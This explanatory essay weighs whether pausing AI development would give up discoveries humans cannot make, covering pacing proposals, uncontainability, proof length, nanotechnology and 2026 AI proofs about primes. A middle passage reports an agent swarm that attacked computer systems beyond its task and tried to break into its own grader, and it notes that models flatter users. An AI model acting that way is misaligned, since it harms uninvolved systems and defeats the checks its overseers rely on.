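# Superhuman AI discovery and what a pause on AI would give up

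## The argument and the terms it uses

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI), also called a moratorium, is a voluntary or legally required halt to developing AI beyond a stated level or of a stated kind. People have proposed one since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Supporters mostly want a pause for safety. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably do what its makers intend, and a halt would give researchers time to find out.

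Opponents of a pause have several replies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that a pause would take the technological lead away from defenders and eventually help attackers. Another objection is that stopping AI would prevent discoveries it may make, including mathematics, medicines and machines that people could not find for themselves, or could not even understand. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is sympathetic to this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

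Laid out in steps, the objection runs:

1. There are valuable discoveries that humans cannot make, or can make only very slowly.
2. AI could make them.
3. A pause would prevent or delay them.
4. That loss outweighs the safety a pause would gain.

The words "only very slowly" in the first premise mean that it covers a drug chemists would have found in forty years anyway. For someone who is ill now, waiting forty years is much the same as never getting the drug. The second premise has been hard to deny outright since November 2026, when a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The third premise depends on what the pause covers.

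Most of the disagreement is over the fourth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), models the trade-off for people now alive and finds even a high probability of catastrophe often worth accepting. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of human extinction, and that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on a long AI winter. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks instead that stopping AI too much would do very little harm compared with stopping it too little, and that a society that wants the technology is unlikely to forget about it for ever. wolajacy and Grace therefore disagree mainly about whether a pause would end. But in wolajacy's own account, Moore's law, the long-run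 growth in computing power, would still push AI forward during the winter, which sounds more like a long delay than a permanent loss.

### Pause, pacing, capability, alignment

A pause on AI can halt work on more capable models while existing models stay in use and developers keep building less capable ones. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause by a single company. The company stops its frontier training runs, which produce its most capable new models, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too. It moves the staff to safety and product work, and it can resume training if its rivals do not follow.

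Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who favours pacing, says that it does not mean halting the training of models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a scheme from Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. Laboratories would adopt common limits based partly on how well their models compress text, and would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. This scheme could turn into a pause, because laboratories that never reached the milestone would have to stay below the limit.

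Superhuman capability means doing a given task better than the best humans can. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division and little else. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In a hospital, for example, a superintelligent system would diagnose better than every specialist on the staff, and would also plan the budget, write the software and negotiate with insurers better than anyone the hospital could hire. The AI of late 2026 is superhuman at a growing number of tasks but still well short of superintelligence.

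Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. For example, a cleaner told to leave no visible dirt can satisfy the instruction by sweeping the dirt under the rug, but an aligned cleaner removes it, as the instruction intended.

### Four senses of "beyond humans"

When people say that a discovery is beyond humans, they may mean only that no human found it. Everyone might still be able to follow it afterwards. In August 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with help from machines, substantially advanced a line of work on the equations of fluid flow. According to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Buckmaster then explained the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

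Or they may mean that nobody has read it yet. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had produced it in eighty-eight hours. The text is 166 pages long and is backed by 616,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. But someone could read it, since even the Lean code would take about 1,700 hours at ten seconds a line, a little under a working year.

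A proof might instead be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Gamburd expects AI to produce such proofs before long, since training rewards proofs that pass the checker and gives no extra reward for ones people can follow. At the same ten seconds a line, forty years of full-time reading covers about 29 million lines, only 47 times the length of the Navier–Stokes code. But length alone does not stop people from understanding a result. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked nearly two thousand cases for them, and Haken estimated that a full printout might fill 30,000 pages. People had devised the strategy and could explain it to each other, and hardly anyone wanted to see the printout.

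The most extreme claim is that humans could not grasp the result even with unlimited time. For a formal proof, this has to mean that no human could ever understand how the steps together explain the result, since each step is small enough for a patient person to check. One proof mentioned in Gamburd's essay hints at this. It is William McCune's thirty-line computer proof about a single axiom that defines groups, a basic structure in algebra, and a reader cannot follow any two lines in a row. Somebody may still explain it, though. A clear example is hard to produce because we cannot tell whether a proof is impossible for humans to understand or just hasn't been understood so far.

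The objection to a pause depends only on the weakest of these claims, that humans have not made the discovery and would be slow to make it. The stronger claims make the loss sound greater, but a cure helps a patient just as much when every pharmacist understands it.

### Finding, verifying, understanding and using

Finding a result means coming up with it, and verifying it means establishing that it is correct or works. Understanding it means knowing why it is correct or works, well enough to explain it and apply it elsewhere. Using it means getting something done with it.

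Gamburd argues that certainty and understanding came together in mathematics for three centuries, because the only way to make a theorem certain was to show it to a human mind. The proof checker Lean separates the two. It produces what Gamburd calls a certificate, whereas a demonstration shows somebody why the theorem is true. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin compares the difference to that between being dropped on the summit of Everest and climbing it. Gamburd fears that journals and prize committees will one day accept certificates that nobody can follow, and that mathematicians would then accept those theorems on authority, as medieval laypeople accepted articles of faith.

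That complaint is serious in pure mathematics, because understanding is much of what mathematicians want. It is less serious in medicine. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the drug relieved pain for about seventy years before John Vane worked out how it acts in 1971.

The distinction also affects how much a pause would give up. Halting AI development would mainly slow the finding of new ideas. If running a clinical trial or building a factory takes up most of the time between idea and benefit, finding ideas faster brings the benefit forward by less than one would hope, and a pause gives up less. Existing AI, which most pauses would leave running, may also keep producing results faster than people can absorb them.

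### Why more capability raises both stakes

If AI can do what no human can, as the second premise holds, then a delay gives up more, but an AI with the wrong goals can also do more harm. People who use the objection do not always consider that greater harm. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion piece from before GPT-5, Hunt even argues for stopping on the grounds that people cannot control AI they cannot understand.

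This matters mainly because capable AI might not have good goals, as Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and this skill can serve bad ends as well as good ones.

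The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is logically possible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that writers go from this possibility to the claim that hostile AI is likely. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that there is a deeper fault. The fear that humans will lose control assumes general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis works only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends, so the two do not form a valid argument for existential risk. But Müller and Cannon also grant that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, which is reason enough to keep taking the danger into account.

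There are reasons to hope that an AI's goals improve as it becomes more capable. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because an organism learns what it needs to survive and flourish. Language models didn't evolve this way, so the point may not apply to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more directly that language models understand morality well and are much less prone than the imagined sand-counter to exploit a badly worded instruction. That is a reason to worry less, but knowing what people want is different from pursuing it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that models have continued to flatter users and use tools unsafely even as they became much more capable.

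In 2026, for example, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei, who calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, says the economic damage was minimal, but that an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. The Navier–Stokes proof also came from a very large group of agents, working at a scale no author could have supervised. The abilities that help such groups prove theorems may well help them break into computer systems too.

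Capability and alignment together give four situations, and a pause looks different in each.

| | Alignment solved | Alignment not solved |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | A pause gives up a great deal and buys little safety, apart from time to guard against deliberate misuse. | A pause gives up a great deal and may avert a catastrophe. The verdict turns on the odds, and on whether the extra time would help to solve alignment. |
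| **Modest capability** | A pause gives up little and prevents little. | A pause gives up little and prevents limited harm. Rules for particular uses might do as well. |

The companies building AI say that alignment is uncertain, but people who mourn the lost cures tend to picture highly capable AI with alignment already solved. A pause might help researchers solve it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safety work takes time and that humanity fails without enough of it, so humanity should at least build the ability to slow down. He accepts that delay would deprive people now alive of some of the benefits. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, though he also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

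Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, reject weighing the benefits against the risks. They argue that unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick, so rushing towards it would bring no cures, and that biomedical research and narrowly focused AI can continue in the meantime. This argument applies at most to superintelligence, since imperfectly aligned systems have already produced theorems.

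Somebody who thinks AI is overrated belongs in the bottom row, where both the loss and the danger are smaller. A sceptic who dismisses the danger as hype should also dismiss the miracle drugs, unless the two depend on different abilities, which they might. A specialist model, built for one field such as protein structure, could help to find a drug but be useless for attacking a network, and crashing a hospital's computers probably takes less skill than curing disease. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a consistent position of this kind. He doubts that automating research tasks will bring an intelligence explosion, but he regards AI development with no humans left in the loop as an important target for regulation. He worries about lost oversight, which can happen even if the AI is not brilliant.

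### The camps, and four questions for each case

Williams uses "superintelligence perspective" for the view that AI will soon automate its own development, far surpass humans and transform the world within years. People who hold this view disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI development, wolajacy would continue it, and Amodei would pace it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and asks whether the industry should set its own speed at all.

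Sceptics expect AI to progress more slowly and less evenly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming a separate species. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sets out the evidence on each side. Ramez Naam, for instance, argues that AI automates only short stretches of research and that returns diminish, while the evaluation group METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, concedes that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change and don't dispute its direction.

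With views this far apart, particular discoveries are a better test than general claims about AI, and four questions connect a discovery to the argument. The first is who else could have found it. If a few specialists would have found it in a year, the first premise is weak in that case. The second is who can check it, which affects how soon the public benefits. A theorem checked in Lean can reach the public much sooner than a drug that needs a ten-year trial. The third is who understands it, which determines whether people can build on the result or only apply it. The fourth is whether a pause would have stopped it. A ban on training larger models would not prevent a discovery made with a model that is already running.

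## Whether a technology can be beyond human understanding: the air conditioner example

People who expect AI to produce technology beyond human understanding often use the example of an air conditioner sent back in time. The example goes back at least to *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an essay on why a smarter agent's options are hard to foresee. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water over surfaces in the rooms. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they would not know the facts that make it work.

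*Strong uncontainability* gives a fuller version of the example, in which people in the tenth century receive an exact blueprint for an air conditioner. They still do not expect it to do anything until someone tells them how pressure is related to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, he says that medieval people would trust the design no more than a mystic pentagram.

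Retellings often add a step in which the recipients build the machine from the plans and are surprised when cold air comes out. This step matters because they can then hold a hand in front of the vent and know within minutes that the machine works, without having any idea why.

### How the machine cools a room

Heat does not flow by itself from a cool room to a hot street. Discover's *Reviews* (1999) describes how nineteenth-century inventors got around this by using the fact that a substance gets hotter when you compress it and colder when it expands.

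Suppose a pump takes in outdoor air at 35 °C and squeezes it to three times its original pressure, fast enough that no heat escapes. For air, the absolute temperature then rises by a factor of 3 to the power 0.286, or about 1.37, from 308 kelvin to 422 kelvin (roughly 148 °C). Air that hot readily loses heat to the street, even in summer. Once the air has cooled to 40 °C, still under pressure, the machine lets it expand and push a piston until it is back at its original pressure. Its absolute temperature falls by the same factor, to about −44 °C. A real machine has losses and would not get so cold, but it could still cool a house.

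Most air conditioners apply the idea to a fluid that boils and condenses, since boiling absorbs a lot of heat. R-134a, a refrigerant common in cars, boils at 5 °C under about three and a half atmospheres of pressure, and at 50 °C under about thirteen. At the lower pressure, the liquid boils and takes heat from the air indoors. The compressor then raises the vapour's pressure until it will condense even at 50 °C, which lets it release the heat outdoors as it turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the pressure again and the cycle repeats.

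People in the eleventh century already knew part of this, since anyone who has sweated in a breeze has felt evaporation cool the skin. They also had other ways to keep cool. The historian Amanda Foreman describes Middle Eastern towers that funnelled wind indoors, and fans that Song China (960–1279) ran partly on water power. According to the encyclopedia article *Air conditioning*, Benjamin Franklin and John Hadley, a Cambridge chemist, showed in 1758 that evaporating liquids such as ether could cool an object below freezing. Ether that evaporates into the open air is lost, but a compressor makes it possible to turn the vapour back into liquid elsewhere and reuse it.

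Building the machine would have been harder than the story suggests. A water wheel could have driven the pump, but eleventh-century workshops had no supply of ether and no experience with gas-tight valves. The sender would have had to include a good deal of instruction in chemistry and metalwork with the plans.

### Missing facts

A person from the eleventh century could still understand the air conditioner. Ibn al-Haytham, who wrote his *Book of Optics* in Cairo early in that century, would surely have followed the explanation above. A teacher could have begun with a fire piston, a closed tube in which one sharp push heats the trapped air enough to light tinder. The people in the example lack facts, and a few weeks of lessons would supply them. The definition of *strong uncontainability* includes this lack of facts. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies that you would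 not expect to work, even after hearing them in full, until someone told you further background facts.

Missing facts are enough to support Yudkowsky's point that nobody can list in advance everything a much smarter agent might try, and so nobody can be sure of having contained it. They are also enough to support the objection to a pause. Jacob Perkins patented a machine that cooled by compressing and evaporating ether only in 1834, and an AI that closed a gap of eight centuries would have greatly helped anyone living in a hot country.

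*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides about how many such surprises remain. People in the tenth century did not know the laws that people used in the twentieth, and it would be odd if we were the first generation to know them all. Human psychology in particular is complicated and has many unknown pathways. On the other side, chemists have measured the rules of chemistry so precisely that even a very clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. And if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens.

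The point about chemistry is a good one for everyday matter, but people can know every law that governs a system and still miss most of what the laws allow. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a chess novice who has learned the rules, and so knows what can legally happen in a game, but still cannot imagine everything a strong program might do.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn made a much stronger claim than the air conditioner example can support. He argued that a mind can be cognitively closed to something, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that thing. A monkey cannot form the idea of an electron, however patiently it is taught, and McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the only species without such limits. *Strong uncontainability* also raises the possibility that some of a superintelligence's powers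 would remain unexplainable to us even after we had seen them, as an air conditioner is to a chimpanzee.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that we can't learn what that property is. We can't observe it through introspection, which doesn't show us our neurons, or by looking at a brain, which doesn't show us experiences. Nor can we infer it, he argues, because when we infer things to explain what we see, we arrive at more things of the same general kind, such as smaller particles.

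The step about inference is weak, because physicists inferred fields and curved spacetime, and neither is much like anything people see. Daniel Dennett added that the monkey is a poor comparison, since it understands neither the question about electrons nor the answer, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to have argued over it for centuries. McGinn can correctly reply that understanding a question does not guarantee being able to understand its answer, but this shows only that closure is possible, and centuries of failure to explain consciousness do not prove that it exists.

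David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, holds the opposite view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person could understand whatever any other being can. He starts from the fact that a simple computer with enough memory can run any program that any other computer can, only more slowly, and so can a person with pencil and paper. If brains understand by computing, then another mind can have no advantage over ours except speed and memory, and we can add to both. Deutsch also thinks that believing in a realm beyond explanation is the same as believing in the supernatural.

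The hosts of the podcast Do You Even Lit? ask whether this means that the dumbest person you know could make advances in quantum physics. Deutsch's view implies that they could, given enough time and interest.

The best reply to Deutsch is that carrying out a program is different from understanding it. In 1980 John Searle described a man who follows rules for shuffling Chinese symbols and never learns any Chinese. *Strong uncontainability* likewise dismisses as trivial the sense in which we could simulate another mind on paper. Simulating a mind by hand would also be impractically slow. If a language model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce a word, a person doing one operation a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce the same word.

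Deutsch can answer that people come to understand something by looking for a better explanation of it, not by simulating it, and that good explanations are short.

Yudkowsky disagrees with Deutsch about how general human minds are. In *Full Transcript: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Bankless podcast* (2023), he says that fully general minds would be as good at programming as at throwing things, and that humans are not. Deutsch could accept this, since people can be bad at something without being incapable of it. Yudkowsky himself says that people could walk on the Moon because parts of our intelligence work in any universe that has regularities. But the objection to a pause requires only that people can be slow, which Deutsch does not deny.

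### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Mathematical logic has an exact version of the question of whether everything true and important has a short explanation. The exact version is whether the length of a theorem limits the length of its shortest proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. There is no general limit that a computer could calculate from the theorem's length.

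1. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem n symbols long had a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given any statement of n symbols, a computer could work out f(n) and list every string of symbols up to that length. There are only finitely many.
3. It could then check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
4. If one is, the statement is provable. If none is, it is not. So the computer could decide, for every statement, whether it is provable.
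5. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so f cannot exist.

So for any computable bound on proof length, even a tower of a thousand exponentials, some theorems have no proof that short. There must be infinitely many such theorems, because a program could store a finite number of exceptions in a table.

Logicians can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write down a provable statement whose proofs are all too long for anyone to read. Let S be the statement "S has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S did have such a proof, one could check it within Peano arithmetic, which would then also prove S false, a contradiction. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S is true. One can even prove S in Peano arithmetic, by checking every shorter string and confirming that none is a proof of S. But since S is true, any such proof has at least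 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no human or AI will ever read one.

Yet a single paragraph showed that S is true by assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot itself prove. Adding this assumption as an axiom gives a proof of S that a person could read.

Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. It concerns a system of arithmetic and a stronger system that adds sets of the weaker system's objects. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems provable in both systems have a proof of some length k in the stronger system but no proof of length f(k) or less in the weaker one. Gödel measured a proof's length in lines rather than symbols.

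This supports Deutsch's side. A theorem's proof can be hopelessly long in one set of axioms and short in another, and people can adopt new axioms. Lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove once and then reuse, shorten proofs without new axioms. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by a tower of exponentials. So a theorem whose proof nobody could read today may get a readable one once somebody finds the right axiom or lemma.

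But the argument about f also applies to the stronger system, so it has unreadable theorems of its own. Somebody also has to find the new axiom or lemma and have good reason to believe it. And these results don't establish whether the theorems people care about are among the bad cases.

Most of the theorems beyond human reach are probably dull. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe all provable statements as a network in which human mathematics is a small part. In their deliberately trivial example of how fast the network grows, ten statements are joined in every possible pair with "and", and the same is then done to the results. After five rounds there are around 10³² statements, which nobody would want to read. Barkeshli and colleagues add that AI has limited computing power too, which suggests to them that humans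 will always have untouched directions to explore. A pause on AI would give up only the theorems that AI could reach and that somebody would want.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things by putting individual molecules in chosen places, is the usual candidate for a technology that only a superintelligence could build. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky says that copying a strawberry down to its cells would take either very primitive nanotechnology or very advanced biotechnology, and that humans have neither.

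In *Engines of Creation* (1986) and then, with detailed calculations, in *Nanosystems* (1992), K. Eric Drexler argued for a machine that would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that the reaction happens only there. Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide at random, but living cells do something closer to what Drexler proposed, since their ribosomes build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Drexler calculated that an arm of stiff, diamond-like material could keep its tip steady enough to hit the right atom despite vibration from heat.

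Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make twelve grams of carbon, so the scheme depends on assemblers that copy themselves. Forty doublings would give a trillion assemblers, which could do the job in about nine minutes. But Smalley thought the assemblers would not work at all. He argued that a machine must control all the atoms around a reaction site to control the reaction, and that the arms needed to do this would not fit because they are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected atoms to stick to the arms and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

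Smalley and Drexler continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal, and that he knew of no equally selective chemistry outside water. Drexler responded that the machine provides the selectivity by keeping molecules apart everywhere except where they should react.

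Drexler has the stronger argument about fingers, because ribosomes build proteins without them. Experimenters have also moved single atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, and in 2003 a team in Osaka used mechanical force to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. These experiments are still a very long way from a factory. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of Drexler's systems, and recommended experiments to find out.

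Later critics question how much of an advantage such machines would offer. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that strong nanotechnology cannot beat the thermodynamic efficiency of living cells. Even so, a machine that used more energy than a cell would be worth having if it made things cells cannot. Robin Hanson's chapter "Dreams of Autarky" questions the idea of a small factory that can make everything it needs, since real factories depend on suppliers all over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky also discussed nanotechnology in their long debate about AI.

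A more general criticism is that intelligence cannot replace experiment. In 2008, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, coined the term "thinkism" for the belief that it can. Yudkowsky had argued for something close to that belief in *That Alien Message*, a parable in which very clever people work out the rules of an outside universe from a tiny amount of data. But even these people get stuck for a time after narrowing the possibilities to two theories, and years of work on their largest computers produce nothing they can decode.

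Nanotechnology is a good test of this criticism because physicists already know the equations of quantum mechanics, which in principle determine how every molecule in Drexler's factory would behave. But a full description of just 300 particles with two states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and test them against experiments. A better mind would choose better approximations and waste fewer experiments, but it would probably still need some.

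Nanotechnology would also be a poor example of something humans cannot understand, because a human thought of it. If an AI built the factory Drexler described, chemists could look up how it worked in his 1992 book.

### Concepts without a human name

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stronger case inside AI itself, where a language model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. The paper separates these from "alien science", Artiles and colleagues' term for ideas that human researchers were unlikely to have but can understand once they hear them. The air conditioner would have been alien science in the eleventh century. With one of the stranger distinctions, researchers might find a pattern inside the model, measure when it is active, and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but still be unable to say what the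 pattern represents.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument that a model could have properties that no description captures. All finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the possible properties of an idealised, continuous space of internal states are too many to number, so most of them have no description. The argument is correct but proves very little. It also shows that most real numbers have no name, and engineers have never needed those numbers. In addition, a real model runs on hardware with a finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any indescribable properties, and they sketch how to look for them.

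*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small neural network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's method looked strange at first, but it turned out to be a familiar one that nobody had taught it: it turned numbers into angles and added them by rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine plus five becomes 270 degrees plus 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. Park points out that the researchers could decode the method only because they already knew Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations. This is some evidence for Deutsch's view, though the network was tiny compared with the models people use now.

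Park thinks the bottleneck is the supply of people with this kind of training. For example, when an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, experts had to discuss and simplify its argument before other mathematicians could build on it. Yet American universities are training fewer of these people. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

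Park doubts that recorded lectures or AI tutors can fill the gap, and says nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching videos of it. The comparison doesn't fit AI tutors, which, unlike videos, can set exercises and correct mistakes. But even with good tutors, it takes years to become a mathematician. If universities stop training mathematicians now, they will be short of people to explain what AI finds, whether or not anyone pauses its development.

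## Two AI proofs about prime numbers, one explained and one not

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced proofs of two closely related statements about prime numbers. Within two weeks, number theorists roughly understood how the first proof works. They confirmed the second in a day, but in early December they were still trying to understand why it works.

### What the two hypotheses state

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 7 or 13. Primes appear irregularly and become rarer as numbers get larger, but a rule approximates their frequency well. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in fourteen. Adding up these frequencies predicts 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual number, 78,498. Below a trillion, the prediction is about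 38,000 too high, out of more than 37 billion primes.

If the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is true, the prediction never gets much worse than this. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the error in the predicted number of primes up to x would then always be less than √x · ln x / (8π) once x passes 2,657. That limit would be about 550 for primes up to a million and 1.1 million for primes up to a trillion.

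Riemann's own statement concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that you get the same function by multiplying together one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, which connects the function to the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be plotted as points on a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they understand them completely. It is also zero at infinitely many points whose real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these points have real part ½, which would put them all on one vertical line.

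Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime count. If a zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows roughly like x to the power β. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so a zero at real part 0.3 would come with another at 0.7, whose wave would soon be much larger. The error is therefore smallest when every zero is on the line. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked the first twelve trillion or so by computer and found them all on the line, but infinitely many remained unchecked.

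The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros never exceed some ceiling below 1. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero has real part exactly 1, but until 2026 they could not rule out zeros with real parts closer and closer to 1. If the ceiling were, say, 0.9, the predicted number of primes with up to a hundred digits would be right in about its first half-dozen digits, compared with about the first forty-five under the full hypothesis.

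### The first proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts written by one of its internal models. MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers, counted 722 of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports 377 results and highlights the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called that proof the most significant thing AI had done in mathematics, by quite a margin.

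Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the release as a whole a watershed in the history of mathematics, but also says that the papers are atrociously written, ignore the usual rules about crediting earlier work, and are sometimes wrong. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, soon invited volunteers, from students to professors, to help rewrite the papers and add missing citations. This is digestion, the work of turning a result that is correct but hard to follow into one that people can understand and teach.

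The quasi-Riemann proof was easier to understand than most, partly because it used techniques that two living number theorists, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. They and others worked through it. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one introduced none. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Humans could have found this proof, since they already had every concept it uses. One reason they didn't may be that they thought the problem needed a new concept, so they had little incentive to spend years trying combinations of old ones. An AI can try a great many combinations with little effort. Most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt each, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science.

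Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. This is because many theorems only need the error in the prime count to be smaller than x by some fixed power of x, and any such power is enough. The power does matter for gaps between primes. Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and János Pintz proved in 2001 that, for large enough x, there is always a prime between x and x + x^0.525. A ceiling of 0.9 on the zeros would only guarantee a prime within a stretch of about x^0.9, so it would not improve on their result.

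### The second proof

Anthropic had meanwhile made partial progress on the full hypothesis. By August 2026, it was reporting that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to make a serious attempt to prove the hypothesis itself. After its first 650 ideas all failed, Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about sixty copies of itself while he sent encouragement. The result left open how far from the line the other 32.8% might be, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

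On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who checked this work, announced a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Instead of a paper, Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments.

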